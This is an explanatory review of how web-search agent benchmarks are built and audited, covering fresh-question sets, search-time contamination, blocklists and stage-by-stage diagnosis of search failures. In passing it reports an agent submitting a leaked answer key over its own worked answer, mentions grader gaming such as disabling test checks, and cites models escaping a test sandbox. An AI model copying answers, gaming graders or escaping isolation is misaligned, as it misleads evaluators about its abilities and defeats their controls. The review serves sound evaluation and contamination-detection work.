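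Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With tools, the avg@4 scores of 11 models ranged from 28.0 for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2 for GPT-5.4, while the same models had scored between 51.4 and 77.3 on BrowseComp. The study reports drops of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results table shows drops from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

These falls don't seem to be due to harder questions. The researchers tested the same people on BrowseComp questions and new ones, and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The researchers conclude that the agents did worse because they could no longer rely on memory.

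The closed-book scores and the human results make this the most plausible main explanation. But the study's claim that the new test has "no memory shortcut" is stronger than its evidence, because only one clue has to be recent. One example question uses a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 to identify a similar, older one in an email marketing tool, and asks for the year of the older vulnerability (2020). A model that already knows about vulnerabilities in marketing software has a head start on this question, even if it can't answer it without searching.

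The models that knew the most BrowseComp answers didn't consistently lose the most points on the new set, so lost memory may not fully explain the falls. MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score was nearly twice GLM 5.1's, but MiniMax M2.5 fell by 32.4 points and GLM 5.1 by 34.1. Closed-book scores measure only complete answers, so GLM 5.1 may have had more partial knowledge that no longer helped. The new questions may also be harder for agents in ways that don't affect people.

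The agents can still search. They scored 28.0 to 43.2 on the new set, close to or above the 31% scored by people, who had at least two hours for the questions they couldn't solve. Every agent did far better than the people on BrowseComp, and the new set removes most of that advantage.

### What the change in rankings is worth

*LiveBrowseComp* also argues that BrowseComp rankings are a poor guide to performance on new facts. It compares rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, but only 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new set.

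With only 11 models, one unusual result can change this correlation a lot. The published scores give a correlation of 0.77 with the new set, slightly higher than the study reports. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on the new set, and it accounts for half of the squared rank differences used to calculate that correlation. Without it, the correlation with the new set rises to 0.92, while the correlation with BrowseComp-ZH stays at about 0.86. Almost all the evidence that the rankings have changed therefore comes from this one model.

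DeepSeek v3.2 may be good at searching but have less stored knowledge than its rivals, in which case its BrowseComp score understates its search ability. But several of the other changes in rank are too small to interpret. For example, Seed 2.0 scored 41.5 on the new set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.4. With 335 questions, random variation in which questions were chosen could easily move a score by two points.

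### Whether new pages are harder to find

The new questions may also have tested the search engine. A page about an obscure film released last month has had little time to attract links, so a search engine may rank it poorly or not list it yet. All the agents used the same search service, and according to the study, that service's coverage may have affected the scores. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports a similar problem in research by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI. The six popular models they tested with web search were weakest at finding relevant news reports.

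The human results weaken this objection, because people also had to find the new pages and did as well as they had on BrowseComp. But people can open a film database and sort it by release date, while an agent in this study depended largely on a list of ten search results. Equal human scores therefore don't guarantee that the pages were equally easy for the agents to find.

For each question, an evaluator could use the annotators' records to find the pages the annotator used, then enter their exact titles into the agent's search tool. If many of the recent pages don't come up, the search engine is responsible for part of the low score. An evaluator could also build a second set of questions about events from several years ago, using the same databases, obscurity filter and annotators. Comparing agents on the two sets would show the effect of recency while keeping the topics and style of the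 questions the same. Closed-book scores on the older set would show how many of its questions the models could already answer.

### LiveNewsBench and the problem of good guesses

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) also uses recent facts, but it doesn't look for obscure ones. The researchers started with major events from Wikipedia's record of current news and collected about five articles on each. They had GPT-5.1 write a question that required information from several of the articles, along with its answer. GPT-5.1 then answered the question again from the same articles, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers disagreed. One of the researchers reviewed the questions that passed the automatic checks, rejecting about 15%, until they had approved 200. A full release, which also includes questions for training models, cost about $700.

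The test questions were about events in November and December 2025. Nine models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of them correctly without search. With up to five searches and five page visits per question, they answered between 27.0% and 84.5% correctly. The gain from search ranged from 17.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 74.5 points for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning switched on.

GPT-5.2 had the highest closed-book score, at 21.5%, even though the events were supposed to be too recent for the models to know. The researchers read some of the correct answers and found that models had reached them by reasoning. One question asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. Several models correctly inferred that it was probably the CIA, given its history of covert operations abroad. The question left only a few agencies to choose from, so they could answer it without knowing about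 the strike.

Some of the 44.5% that MiniMax M2.5 scored closed-book on BrowseComp, an older test, must come from reasoning like that in this example rather than from memorised answers. An evaluator could roughly estimate how often a model can succeed by inference and luck alone by testing it closed-book on recent questions in the same style, with similar types of answer.

Adding recent facts to a test doesn't always stop a model from answering from memory. FreshQA and SealQA-Hard keep the same questions over time but update the answers, many of which change slowly or predictably. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan found that, without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA and 46.5% on SealQA-Hard, compared with 20.5% on LiveNewsBench. Even on FreshQA's fast-changing questions, it scored 46.8%.

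A low score with tools can also come from trouble using the tools. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 48.0% on LiveNewsBench, but it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 44% of the samples. Its 34-point gain therefore reflects both its ability to find news and its trouble using this search tool.

*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set, built with three cooperating AI agents. It has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and each answer depends on information from 2026. People solved 22% of a sample within two hours. Claude Opus 4.8 led the English results, scoring 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without them. On the Chinese questions, it scored 14.0% without tools.

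| | LiveBrowseComp | LiveNewsBench | EvoBrowseComp (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Obscure, from the 90 days before construction | Major news from November and December 2025 | From 1 January 2026 onwards |
| Question writers | People | A language model, with human review | AI agents, with human checks on a sample |
| Limit on searching | 250 steps | 5 searches and 5 page visits | 40 tool calls |
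| Score without tools | Below 2% | 3.5–21.5% | 0–9.0% |
| Score with tools | 28.0–43.2% | 27.0–84.5% for the same models | 16.5–46.2% |

The very low closed-book scores on LiveBrowseComp suggest that filtering for obscurity helps prevent models from answering from memory. The comparison is imperfect because the sets used different models and instructions, and a US government agency is easier to guess than the title of an eight-minute film. The high scores on LiveNewsBench show that search engines can find recent pages when many news outlets cover an event. If recency does hurt agents on LiveBrowseComp, it probably does so in combination with obscurity.

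The other sets also give mixed evidence about DeepSeek v3.2, the model responsible for most of the change in rankings. It scored highest on LiveNewsBench among the models run in the researchers' own harness. In English on EvoBrowseComp, it came ninth out of 12, behind two models it had beaten on LiveBrowseComp. EvoBrowseComp's limit of 40 tool calls lowered the scores of some newer DeepSeek models and may have affected v3.2 too. Its strong result on LiveBrowseComp is therefore a reason to test it further, but doesn't establish that it searches unusually well.

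All these sets become less useful with age. A model trained in late 2026 may have learned about films and vulnerabilities from the start of the year, so the scores below 2% on LiveBrowseComp apply only to the models tested. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan plan to replace their questions every quarter. Wang and colleagues plan a yearly update that removes any question most leading models can answer without tools. An evaluator who uses one of these sets on a newer model should first repeat the closed-book test, then report that result alongside the score with tools.

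## Checking whether the answer was copied

A low closed-book score makes it unlikely that a model remembered the answers, but an agent with a search tool can still find the answer key online. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a 2025 Scale AI study by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, named this problem search-time contamination. It occurs when a search returns material derived from the test that contains clues to the answer, usually a page that reprints the question with its answer.

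Leakage into training data happens before the agent searches, when the test questions are part of the text a model learns from. A closed-book test can expose some of that leakage, but it can't detect an answer the agent will find only once it has its tools. Keeping the questions private until after training doesn't prevent this if they are online by the time the agent searches. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) conclude in *Benchmark Contamination* that evaluators have to certify each run, because a test's designers can't know which pages somebody else's agent will open.

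The question expects an agent to find the answer in an ordinary source, such as a list of Anton Verrel's works, so finding it on a web page isn't in itself contamination. The US standards agency NIST separates contamination from "grader gaming", where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a programming test. Blocking web pages doesn't prevent grader gaming.

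### How to check

The evaluator first needs the agent's search queries, the URLs and snippets they returned, and the full text of every page the agent opened. If the harness summarises pages before the model reads them, it should also save the originals, because a summary can drop the reprinted question and keep the answer.

The next step is to scan this material for the question and the reference answer. A program can find the longest passage that a page shares with the question and divide its length by the question's length. If the ratio is high, the page probably contains a copy of the question, and a language model can then judge whether the answer appears with it. NIST found it useful to start with "overzealous" automated reviewers and refine their instructions after checking the flagged runs by hand, because false alarms are easier to discard than missing cases are to notice. The scan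 should cover wrong answers as well as right ones, because an evaluator who reruns only the successes with the page blocked will see some of them fail by chance and may blame the block.

The evaluator then classifies each hit. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no evidence of a leak, to 3, for an agent that demonstrably obtained the answer and passed as a result. It is hard to tell from a trajectory alone whether the agent passed because of the leak. *Glasseek*, for example, describes an agent that searched for a question's exact wording and found a labelled answer, but had already worked out the same answer from independent sources.

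Rerunning the affected questions with the leaking pages blocked gives better evidence. The budget and everything else should stay the same, and the evaluator should scan the new runs as well, in case the agent has found another copy. The inflation of the overall score is then:

share of questions affected × (accuracy before blocking − accuracy after blocking)

Suppose the invented agent that answered 58 of 100 questions correctly found leaked answers to 6 of the 100 and got 5 of those 6 right. With the leaks blocked, it gets 3 of the 6 right. The leaks inflated its score by 6% × (83% − 50%), or 2 percentage points, so the evaluator should report 58% before blocking and 56% after, along with the number of questions affected and the list of blocked pages.

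A simpler policy is to mark every affected answer wrong. Anthropic did this on Humanity's Last Exam after people had confirmed each case, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The policy takes little effort and is hard to game, but it assumes that the agent couldn't have solved any of those questions without copying. In the example, it would lower the score to 53%.

### What blocking does to scores

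In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models.

The paper's summary figure of about 3% of questions is accurate for Humanity's Last Exam, where all three agents were close to 3.4%, but rates were about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one run, an agent calculated a wrong answer, compared it with the labelled answer in an uploaded copy of the exam, and submitted the labelled one.

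On Humanity's Last Exam, the Sonar Deep Research agent was about 20 points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers asked them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Blocking Hugging Face also lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on contaminated GPQA questions, an effect the simple comparison had missed because the agents did no better on those questions than on others.

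Even if the 15% means percentage points, a drop of that size on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall Humanity's Last Exam score by only about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small changes can decide rankings, but half a point wouldn't have closed the 2.2-point gap between the two OpenAI models they mention.

But their detector checked only web addresses, so it could have missed many copies. It flagged any Hugging Face address containing a short form of the test's name, such as "hle" for Humanity's Last Exam. The published code would therefore flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address, but miss a copy of the exam whose address spelled "HLE" in capitals, as well as any copy on another site. When the researchers restricted searches to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. This might be because the restriction removed leaked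 answers on other sites, or equally because it removed useful new pages.

*Glasseek* found larger effects on BrowseComp in 2026. It flagged a run only if a query or web address pointed to benchmark material and a language model confirmed that the returned content matched the question. The leaks included other agents' published trajectories and a GitHub discussion correcting a reference answer. Across five agents, leaks affected 2.1% to 11.2% of runs, and blocking them lowered overall scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points.

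The agent Agents-A1 lost the most. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, and its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, dropping it below the Glasseek team's own model, at 61.6%. Apodex-mini encountered leaks in 3.3% of its runs but could solve most of those questions anyway, so its overall score fell only from 64.2% to 64.1%. The simpler policy of marking all affected answers wrong would have lowered its score to about 61.5%, which would have been much too harsh for this agent.

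### Three grades of leak

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face. They ran the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical and scientific questions, many of which come from professional exams that revision sites and forums copy freely. They distinguished three grades of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include an address that suggests test material, such as a dataset's name or a flashcard site. The researchers detected these with a list of address patterns.
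- **Question context:** a page contains the wording of the question, or very specific context for it, without the answer. They measured this by the longest passage shared with the question.
- **Explicit answer:** a page contains the question together with its correct answer. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro judged this, under instructions to reject similar questions with different details and general medical knowledge that merely helps someone deduce the answer.

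People checked samples of the explicit-answer verdicts and found that about 95% were correct on MedQA. On part of Medbullets, all the sampled verdicts were correct and the judge found 83% of the leaks, but the 83% is based on at most a dozen leaks.

| Test | Questions | Any grade of leak | Explicit answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
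| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Only explicit answers consistently helped the agent. After finding one, it was between 2.2 and 8.9 times as likely to reach a correct answer at each step, depending on the test. Sometimes it first chose the wrong letter because a website listed the options in a different order, then corrected itself a step or two later. The agent was more accurate on questions with suspicious addresses in four tests and less accurate in two. On MedQA and MedMCQA, it did worse than average when it found the question without the answer, perhaps because those questions were harder.

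The paper's headline finding is that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions with no suspicious addresses. Wang and colleagues assume that questions with and without suspicious addresses are equally difficult, and they didn't rerun the agent with the leaks blocked. The agent found explicit answers to three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most about 2 points.

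The effect on MedMCQA may be larger than the headline figure. The agent got about 95% of questions right when it found an explicit answer, compared with about 85% of the rest. If it would have got 85% of the leaked questions right without the leaked answers, those answers added about 2.5 points to its score. If it would have got only 72.5% of them right, matching its closed-book score, they added about 5.4 points. Search added nearly 15 points in total, so most of the gain on this test probably came from other pages. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points although the agent found explicit answers to fewer than 1% of the questions.

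A high leak rate can inflate a score only slightly. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. They would raise the score far more for a model that knew less medicine.

### Why longer searches meet more leaks

Each extra page an agent opens is another chance to find the answer key. If each page has a 0.1% chance of containing it, the agent has about a 2% chance of finding it within 20 pages and an 18% chance within 200. In real searches the pages aren't independent, and the risk may rise as a run continues. On four of the five tests that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent that had found the text of a question was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find its answer at each later step. An agent that has run out of ordinary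 leads may also start searching for the question's exact wording.

Several of the leaks in *Glasseek* came more than 100 recorded events into a run, so a tighter budget would have prevented them, but others came within the first 20. Anthropic found unintended solutions on BrowseComp more often with several agents (0.87% of problems) than with one (0.24%). Han and colleagues' results are less clear because Sonar Deep Research, which Perplexity built for longer investigations, came across leaks about twice as often as the other two agents on GPQA, but no more often on the other tests.

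Some of a score's rise with budget may therefore come from leaked answers. The invented agent's score rose 12 points, from 46% to 58%, when its budget grew tenfold. Blocking the leaks lowers the second score to 56%. If it also lowers the first to 45%, the rise is 11 points, so leaks account for 1 of the original 12. Checking only the largest budget would show that the 58% was inflated, but not how much of the rise came from leaks.

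### Preventing leaks, and what it costs

Blocklists are the usual precaution. Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam blocks some individual papers and social media posts, but also all of Hugging Face and Course Hero, a site for study materials. Blocking whole sites removes many copies at once, but it also removes model documentation and lecture notes that an agent might legitimately use, so the agent's score may fall for reasons unrelated to copying. Wang and colleagues' address patterns, which include the words "question" and "test", are reasonable for flagging pages to inspect. A blocklist that used them could remove any page with "latest" in its address, because "latest" contains "test".

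A blocklist can also remove legitimate evidence. An evaluator can measure how much this lowers accuracy by rerunning a random sample of uncontaminated questions with the same blocklist. If accuracy falls from 60% to 59%, the effect is small. If it falls to 50%, the loss of legitimate evidence probably also explains part of the drop on the contaminated questions.

Programming tests present the same trade-off. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans agents from fetching web pages and using commands that show a project's history, which may contain the official fix. The paper acknowledges that some bug reports link to pages an agent needs to understand the problem. Programmers also have good reasons to read a project's history, so the score measures performance under unusually restrictive conditions.

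Blocklists only cover copies that somebody has thought of. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap tools for large workloads, therefore used both a blocklist and a second agent that audited all 60 runs. Using both is better than using either alone. Telling the agent not to look for the answers is a poor substitute, because the evaluator would have to trust that the agent complied.

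Gating a dataset makes people register or agree to terms before they can download it. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were both gated, but other people had uploaded copies that anyone could download. Some had removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers find test material and exclude it from training. Gating is still worth doing because it takes honest researchers little effort and reduces casual copying, but it can't remove copies that have already been posted elsewhere.

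A fixed document collection, like the one Chen and colleagues built, prevents agents from finding new copies on the live web, but it also no longer tests them there. Cutting off the network works only if the agent can't get past the barrier around it, and Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. Fresh questions, such as those in *LiveBrowseComp*, have had less time to spread, but they lose that protection once someone posts them with their answers.

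Publishing trajectories lets other people check for copying, but it can also spread test data. Han and colleagues warned of this risk when they released their complete logs for auditing. A sensible compromise would be to restrict access to the logs and encrypt the questions and answers. Readers often lack even a basic description of the precautions evaluators took against copying. Angulo and colleagues examined 21 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations where an agent could have obtained answers during the test. Only one fully described how the evaluators had guarded against this.

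## Finding which stage of the search produced the answer

Even after an evaluator has ruled out leaked answers, a correct answer can depend on several abilities. The agent has to write a query that could find the right page, and the search engine has to return that page. The agent then has to open the page, use what it contains and submit an answer. A very good search engine may make up for an agent's poor queries, and an agent that finds every page it needs may still score badly because it never stops searching.

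An evaluator can separate these stages by doing one of them for the agent and measuring how much the score changes.

| Stage | What to look for in the trajectory | How to do it for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a query | The words in each query and where they first appeared | Supply queries, or rules for writing them |
| Retrieving the page | The rank of each supporting page in the results | Use a better retriever, or put the page first |
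| Opening the page | The pages opened and the text that reached the model | Put the relevant passage into the context |
| Using the evidence | Whether the reasoning or the next query changes | State the needed facts without surrounding text |
| Answering | Whether the run ended in an answer, a refusal or a limit | Remove the search tool and ask for an answer |

Helping an agent at one stage also lets it skip the earlier stages. An agent given the right passage doesn't need to find or open the page, so the evaluator has to compare its score with the score it gets when the page is only placed first in the search results. The difference is how much the score drops because the agent fails to open the page.

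### Changing the search engine but not the agent

These comparisons are hard to run on the live web because search companies don't disclose how they rank pages, and both the rankings and the pages change. BrowseComp-Plus solves this with its fixed collection of 100,195 documents. To build it, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asked for web pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 of the 1,266 questions because o3 produced no usable evidence, and another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages.

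Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the text that supported each clue and looked for other pages when the evidence was insufficient. The 830 questions that passed have an average of 6.1 evidence documents. About three of these are "gold" documents, which contain the answer or let a reader work it out. If a question asks how many papers someone published and the answer is seven, a gold document might be a web page that lists them.

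The collection also needed misleading documents. The researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each, and added the resulting pages.

An evaluator can search this collection with any retriever. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network, converts queries and documents into lists of numbers and compares the lists, so it can match "physician" with "surgeon". In the main experiments, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

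In 2025, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with the BM25 retriever and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The model, instructions and documents were the same, so the 14-point gain came from the retriever. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5 found 79% of the evidence documents instead of 62%, and made slightly fewer searches (21.7 per question instead of 23.2). With Google's live search, it scored 59.9%.

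But this gain also depends on the model. The same change added 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 7 for Qwen3-32B, which made about one search per question. It also reversed some rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Sonnet 4 by about 5 points with BM25 but lost to it by 8 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. An evaluator comparing how well models search should therefore test them with at least two retrievers.

The paper's ACL 2026 version also reports the effects of changing other stages, all with Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever. GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% when it saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. A tool for opening whole documents raised this to 43.6%. Having a second model reorder the top 20 results raised it to 47.1%, with almost no change in the number of searches. Given all the evidence documents without having to search, GPT-4.1 scored 93.5%. It could therefore read and combine the evidence,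 so most of its errors came from earlier stages. However, this last test also removed the misleading documents, which made reading easier than in a real search.

The collection's main weakness is that it is certain to contain the evidence for every question, and o3 chose most of the starting pages. Models that search like o3 may find those pages unusually easy to reach. Chen and colleagues tested whether the collection was too small by adding nearly ten million other documents. Qwen3-32B's score with the better retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, but that retriever still outperformed the other one.

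### Newer agents on the same collection

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* ran six open models on BrowseComp-Plus in 2026, all with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the same harness. GLM 5.1 did best, with 74.1% correct and a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b did worst, with 38.0% correct and a median of 33 searches.

The study classified each error as a retrieval gap if the agent had not retrieved a gold document, and as a utilization gap if it had. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the six agents. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, scored within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but slightly more than half of its errors were utilization gaps, so agents with similar scores can need different fixes.

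Some of the errors that the study calls utilization gaps probably occurred at the stage where the agent opens documents. Search results showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contains the answer in those tokens. For these questions, an agent could retrieve a gold document but miss the answer by not opening it, and most runs opened only one to three documents.

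Across the six agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of evidence documents retrieved. Six agents are too few for this to mean much, but the same pattern appeared within individual questions, where agents usually answered correctly if they retrieved a gold document and almost never did if they missed it.

The correlation can't show whether an agent relied on the retrieved documents or on memory, because memory can lead it to the evidence as well as to the answer. For example, an agent that remembers *The Cork Oak* will probably search for that title and retrieve a gold document straight away.

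### Supplying the facts

A search agent can also find the facts it needs and still fail because the reasoning is too hard. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-AGENT*, made this less likely by using arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. They separated each problem's question from its facts, rewrote every fact as a document, and put all 32,315 documents in one database. A question might ask how much Laura spent in total, while the price of the flour is in one receipt and the price of the chocolate in another. The agent sees only the question and has to search for the facts.

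GPT-5 scored 67% when it had to search, about 33 points lower than when it received all the documents. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by about 80 points. The arithmetic was the same in both conditions, so the drops came from having to work out what was missing and find it.

GPT-5 found every relevant document in only 52% of the tasks, so it must have answered at least 14% of the tasks correctly without all the relevant documents. Some of the missing facts may have been unnecessary or easy to guess. GPT-5 may also have remembered some of the original problems, which come from GSM8K, a widely copied test set. A closed-book test would help separate these explanations.

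When Zhu and colleagues told three weaker models to continue searching each time they tried to stop, accuracy rose only slightly. They then sorted the documents into 250 topics and found that more accurate models more often returned to a topic after leaving it. They treat returning to a topic as a core skill, but it takes at least three tool calls, and seven of the 12 models averaged fewer than three. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how soon the weaker models stopped.

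*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses invented facts to make its questions much harder to answer from memory. Its 1,608 questions concern real people and companies in imaginary future events, such as football transfers in 2027. Each question has a list of these facts that determine the answer. Another language model stands in for the search engine and writes four news snippets for each query, using the list as its only source of truth. The agent reads the snippets directly, so there is no stage in which it opens pages.

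The study gives the agent the question in three settings, with different amounts of help. In Setting A, the agent also gets every fact but no search tool. In Setting B, it gets the search tool and advice on writing queries. In Setting C, it gets the tool and only basic instructions.

| Model | A: all facts supplied | B: search with advice | C: search without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% |
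| MiniMax M2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 19.1% | 7.4% |

The large drop from Setting A to Setting C means that gathering the facts was much harder for these agents than combining them. Qwen3-32B was the best of the four at combining facts. But in Setting C it made only about two searches per question and found 12% of the facts, while MindWatcher made nearly nine searches per question and found 35%.

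The difference between B and C is harder to interpret because the simulated search engine returns a fact only when the agent asks for one thing about one person or company. A query comparing two clubs' away goals returns vague commentary, even though a real search engine might find an article with that comparison. Part of the benefit of the advice therefore comes from telling the agent about a rule it wouldn't encounter elsewhere. Tongyi DeepResearch, which its developers trained for ordinary web search, found a fact with 8.5% of its queries without the advice and 29.7% with it.

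The study also lacks a closed-book test, which would show how often the agents could guess the answer. On the hardest questions, GPT-5 found an average of 8.4% of the facts but answered 22.1% correctly. If a correct answer required finding every fact, GPT-5 couldn't have scored above 8.4%. Many of the questions ask which of two named rivals comes out ahead, so lucky guesses probably account for some of the difference.

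### What happens when the right page is in the results

Pagadala and colleagues tested the later stages in November 2026 by giving agents a wrong answer to correct. They ran each question both without a hint and with a wrong hint worded as a tentative guess. The wrong hint was usually an answer the model had given without searching. In every run, the agent searched the BrowseComp-Plus collection. It saw a title and a 500-character preview for each of five results, and had to open a page to read more.

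On 100 questions, the hint raised the share of runs that ended in the hinted wrong answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that adopted the hint had retrieved a gold page that would have corrected the mistake, but only three had opened one. None of the 21 Nemotron runs had retrieved a gold page. Qwen3.5 therefore usually failed after retrieval, while Nemotron failed at retrieval, so a better search engine would probably have helped Nemotron more.

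The hint doesn't seem to have made the agents search worse. Nemotron retrieved 31% of the gold pages with the hint and 25% without it, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 19%. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 29% to 26%. These changes could be chance, since an unchanged rerun of Qwen3.5 differed by four points. The agents probably fell back on the hint when their searches failed, so it mostly replaced other wrong answers or missing ones.

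The researchers then helped the agents with one stage after another, on about 25 questions for each model. First they put a gold page at the top of the first search results. The page was always in view, but the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, although Nemotron's gain could have been due to chance.

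In the next test, putting the decisive passage directly into the model's context raised accuracy over unaided search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and by 26 for Nemotron. Qwen3.5 could evidently use the passage once it had the text, and its main difficulty was reaching it.

In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer, although the passage had been in its context from the start. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26, and it had scored 89% on the same questions and passages without a search tool. Most of its failures at this point came from not finishing. A few came from the grader, which rejected correct answers in bold, so an evaluator should read the failed runs before attributing the failures to the agent.

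In a separate comparison, Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from five to 20. The agents retrieved more gold pages, but they didn't open them more often, and accuracy hardly changed. A better retriever did produce large gains on BrowseComp-Plus, but in that experiment the agent automatically received the first 512 tokens of every result, several times as much text as a 500-character preview. Retrieving a page therefore gave the agent much of what it would have got by opening it.

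### Tracing a run backwards

Most evaluators have only the trajectories from an ordinary run. To find which stage of the search produced the answer in one of them, they need the same records as for a leak check, plus the order of the results, the exact text that reached the model, and the reason the run ended.

The evaluator finds where the answer first appears. If that is on a page, the evaluator then finds the query that retrieved the page and the words that made the query work. Those words came from the question, an earlier page or the model's own reasoning. If they came from an earlier page, the evaluator repeats the process for that page.

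The agent that had never come across Anton Verrel began with a query that used only words from the question, which found a local history page containing his surname. It used the surname in a later query and found a list of works, where the quartet's title first appeared. The agent that remembered Verrel mentioned both the surname and the title in its opening reasoning, before any search. Both agents gave the same answer, but only the first got from the question to the answer with evidence for each step.

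*LiveBrowseComp* traced queries in a similar way on BrowseComp-Plus. More than half of each model's queries began in its own reasoning, and this share rose above 60% later in the runs. The study also measured how often agents used the retrieved evidence that supported the answer, counting evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The four models used between 24.7% (GLM 5.1) and 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of this evidence.

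The study explains this result, like that of its evidence-blocked test, by saying that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The traces are consistent with that explanation, but some very good searches would produce similar traces.

### What a trace can get wrong

A query that begins in the model's reasoning doesn't have to contain a remembered answer. An agent that can't find the garden might reason that a retired ship's surgeon would probably settle near a port, then search for botanical gardens in port cities. This is a sensible way to narrow the search, and a human researcher might do the same. The rise in such queries later in the runs is also unsurprising, because an agent still searching after many rounds has often run out of leads from the pages it has read.

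An evaluator could test the study's explanation by tracing queries on questions too recent for the model to know. If over half the queries still began in the model's reasoning, most of those would have to be hypotheses instead of remembered answers. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that many runs on BrowseComp ended after very few searches, and that these short runs largely disappeared on its new questions. This suggests that agents were confirming remembered answers in the short runs, but it is weaker evidence about the long ones.

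The written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the model. An agent might recognise Verrel's name from training but mention it only after seeing it on a page, which would make the page look like the source. Or the model might get an idea from a preview and later present it as its own. A trace is useful for showing the order in which information appeared in the log, but the place where a name first appears isn't necessarily where the model got it.

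The figures for unused evidence depend heavily on how the study counted. If an agent reads about the storm in round 5 and uses it to check its answer in round 12, a count limited to three rounds misses that use. The study may also count each retrieval of the same document separately. If a page comes up in four searches and the agent needs it only once, three of those retrievals could count as unused.

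Chen and colleagues told agents to cite sources in the final answer and measured what share of the retrieved evidence documents they cited. This related measure gave much higher figures. With the better retriever, GPT-5 cited 77%, and the other models that gave citations cited between 56% and 78%. A citation doesn't prove that the agent relied on a document, and the two studies tested different models. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that agents counted as using evidence less than a third of the time ignored it the rest of the time. An evaluator should recalculate the rate of use with windows of three rounds, ten rounds and the whole run, and count each document only once.

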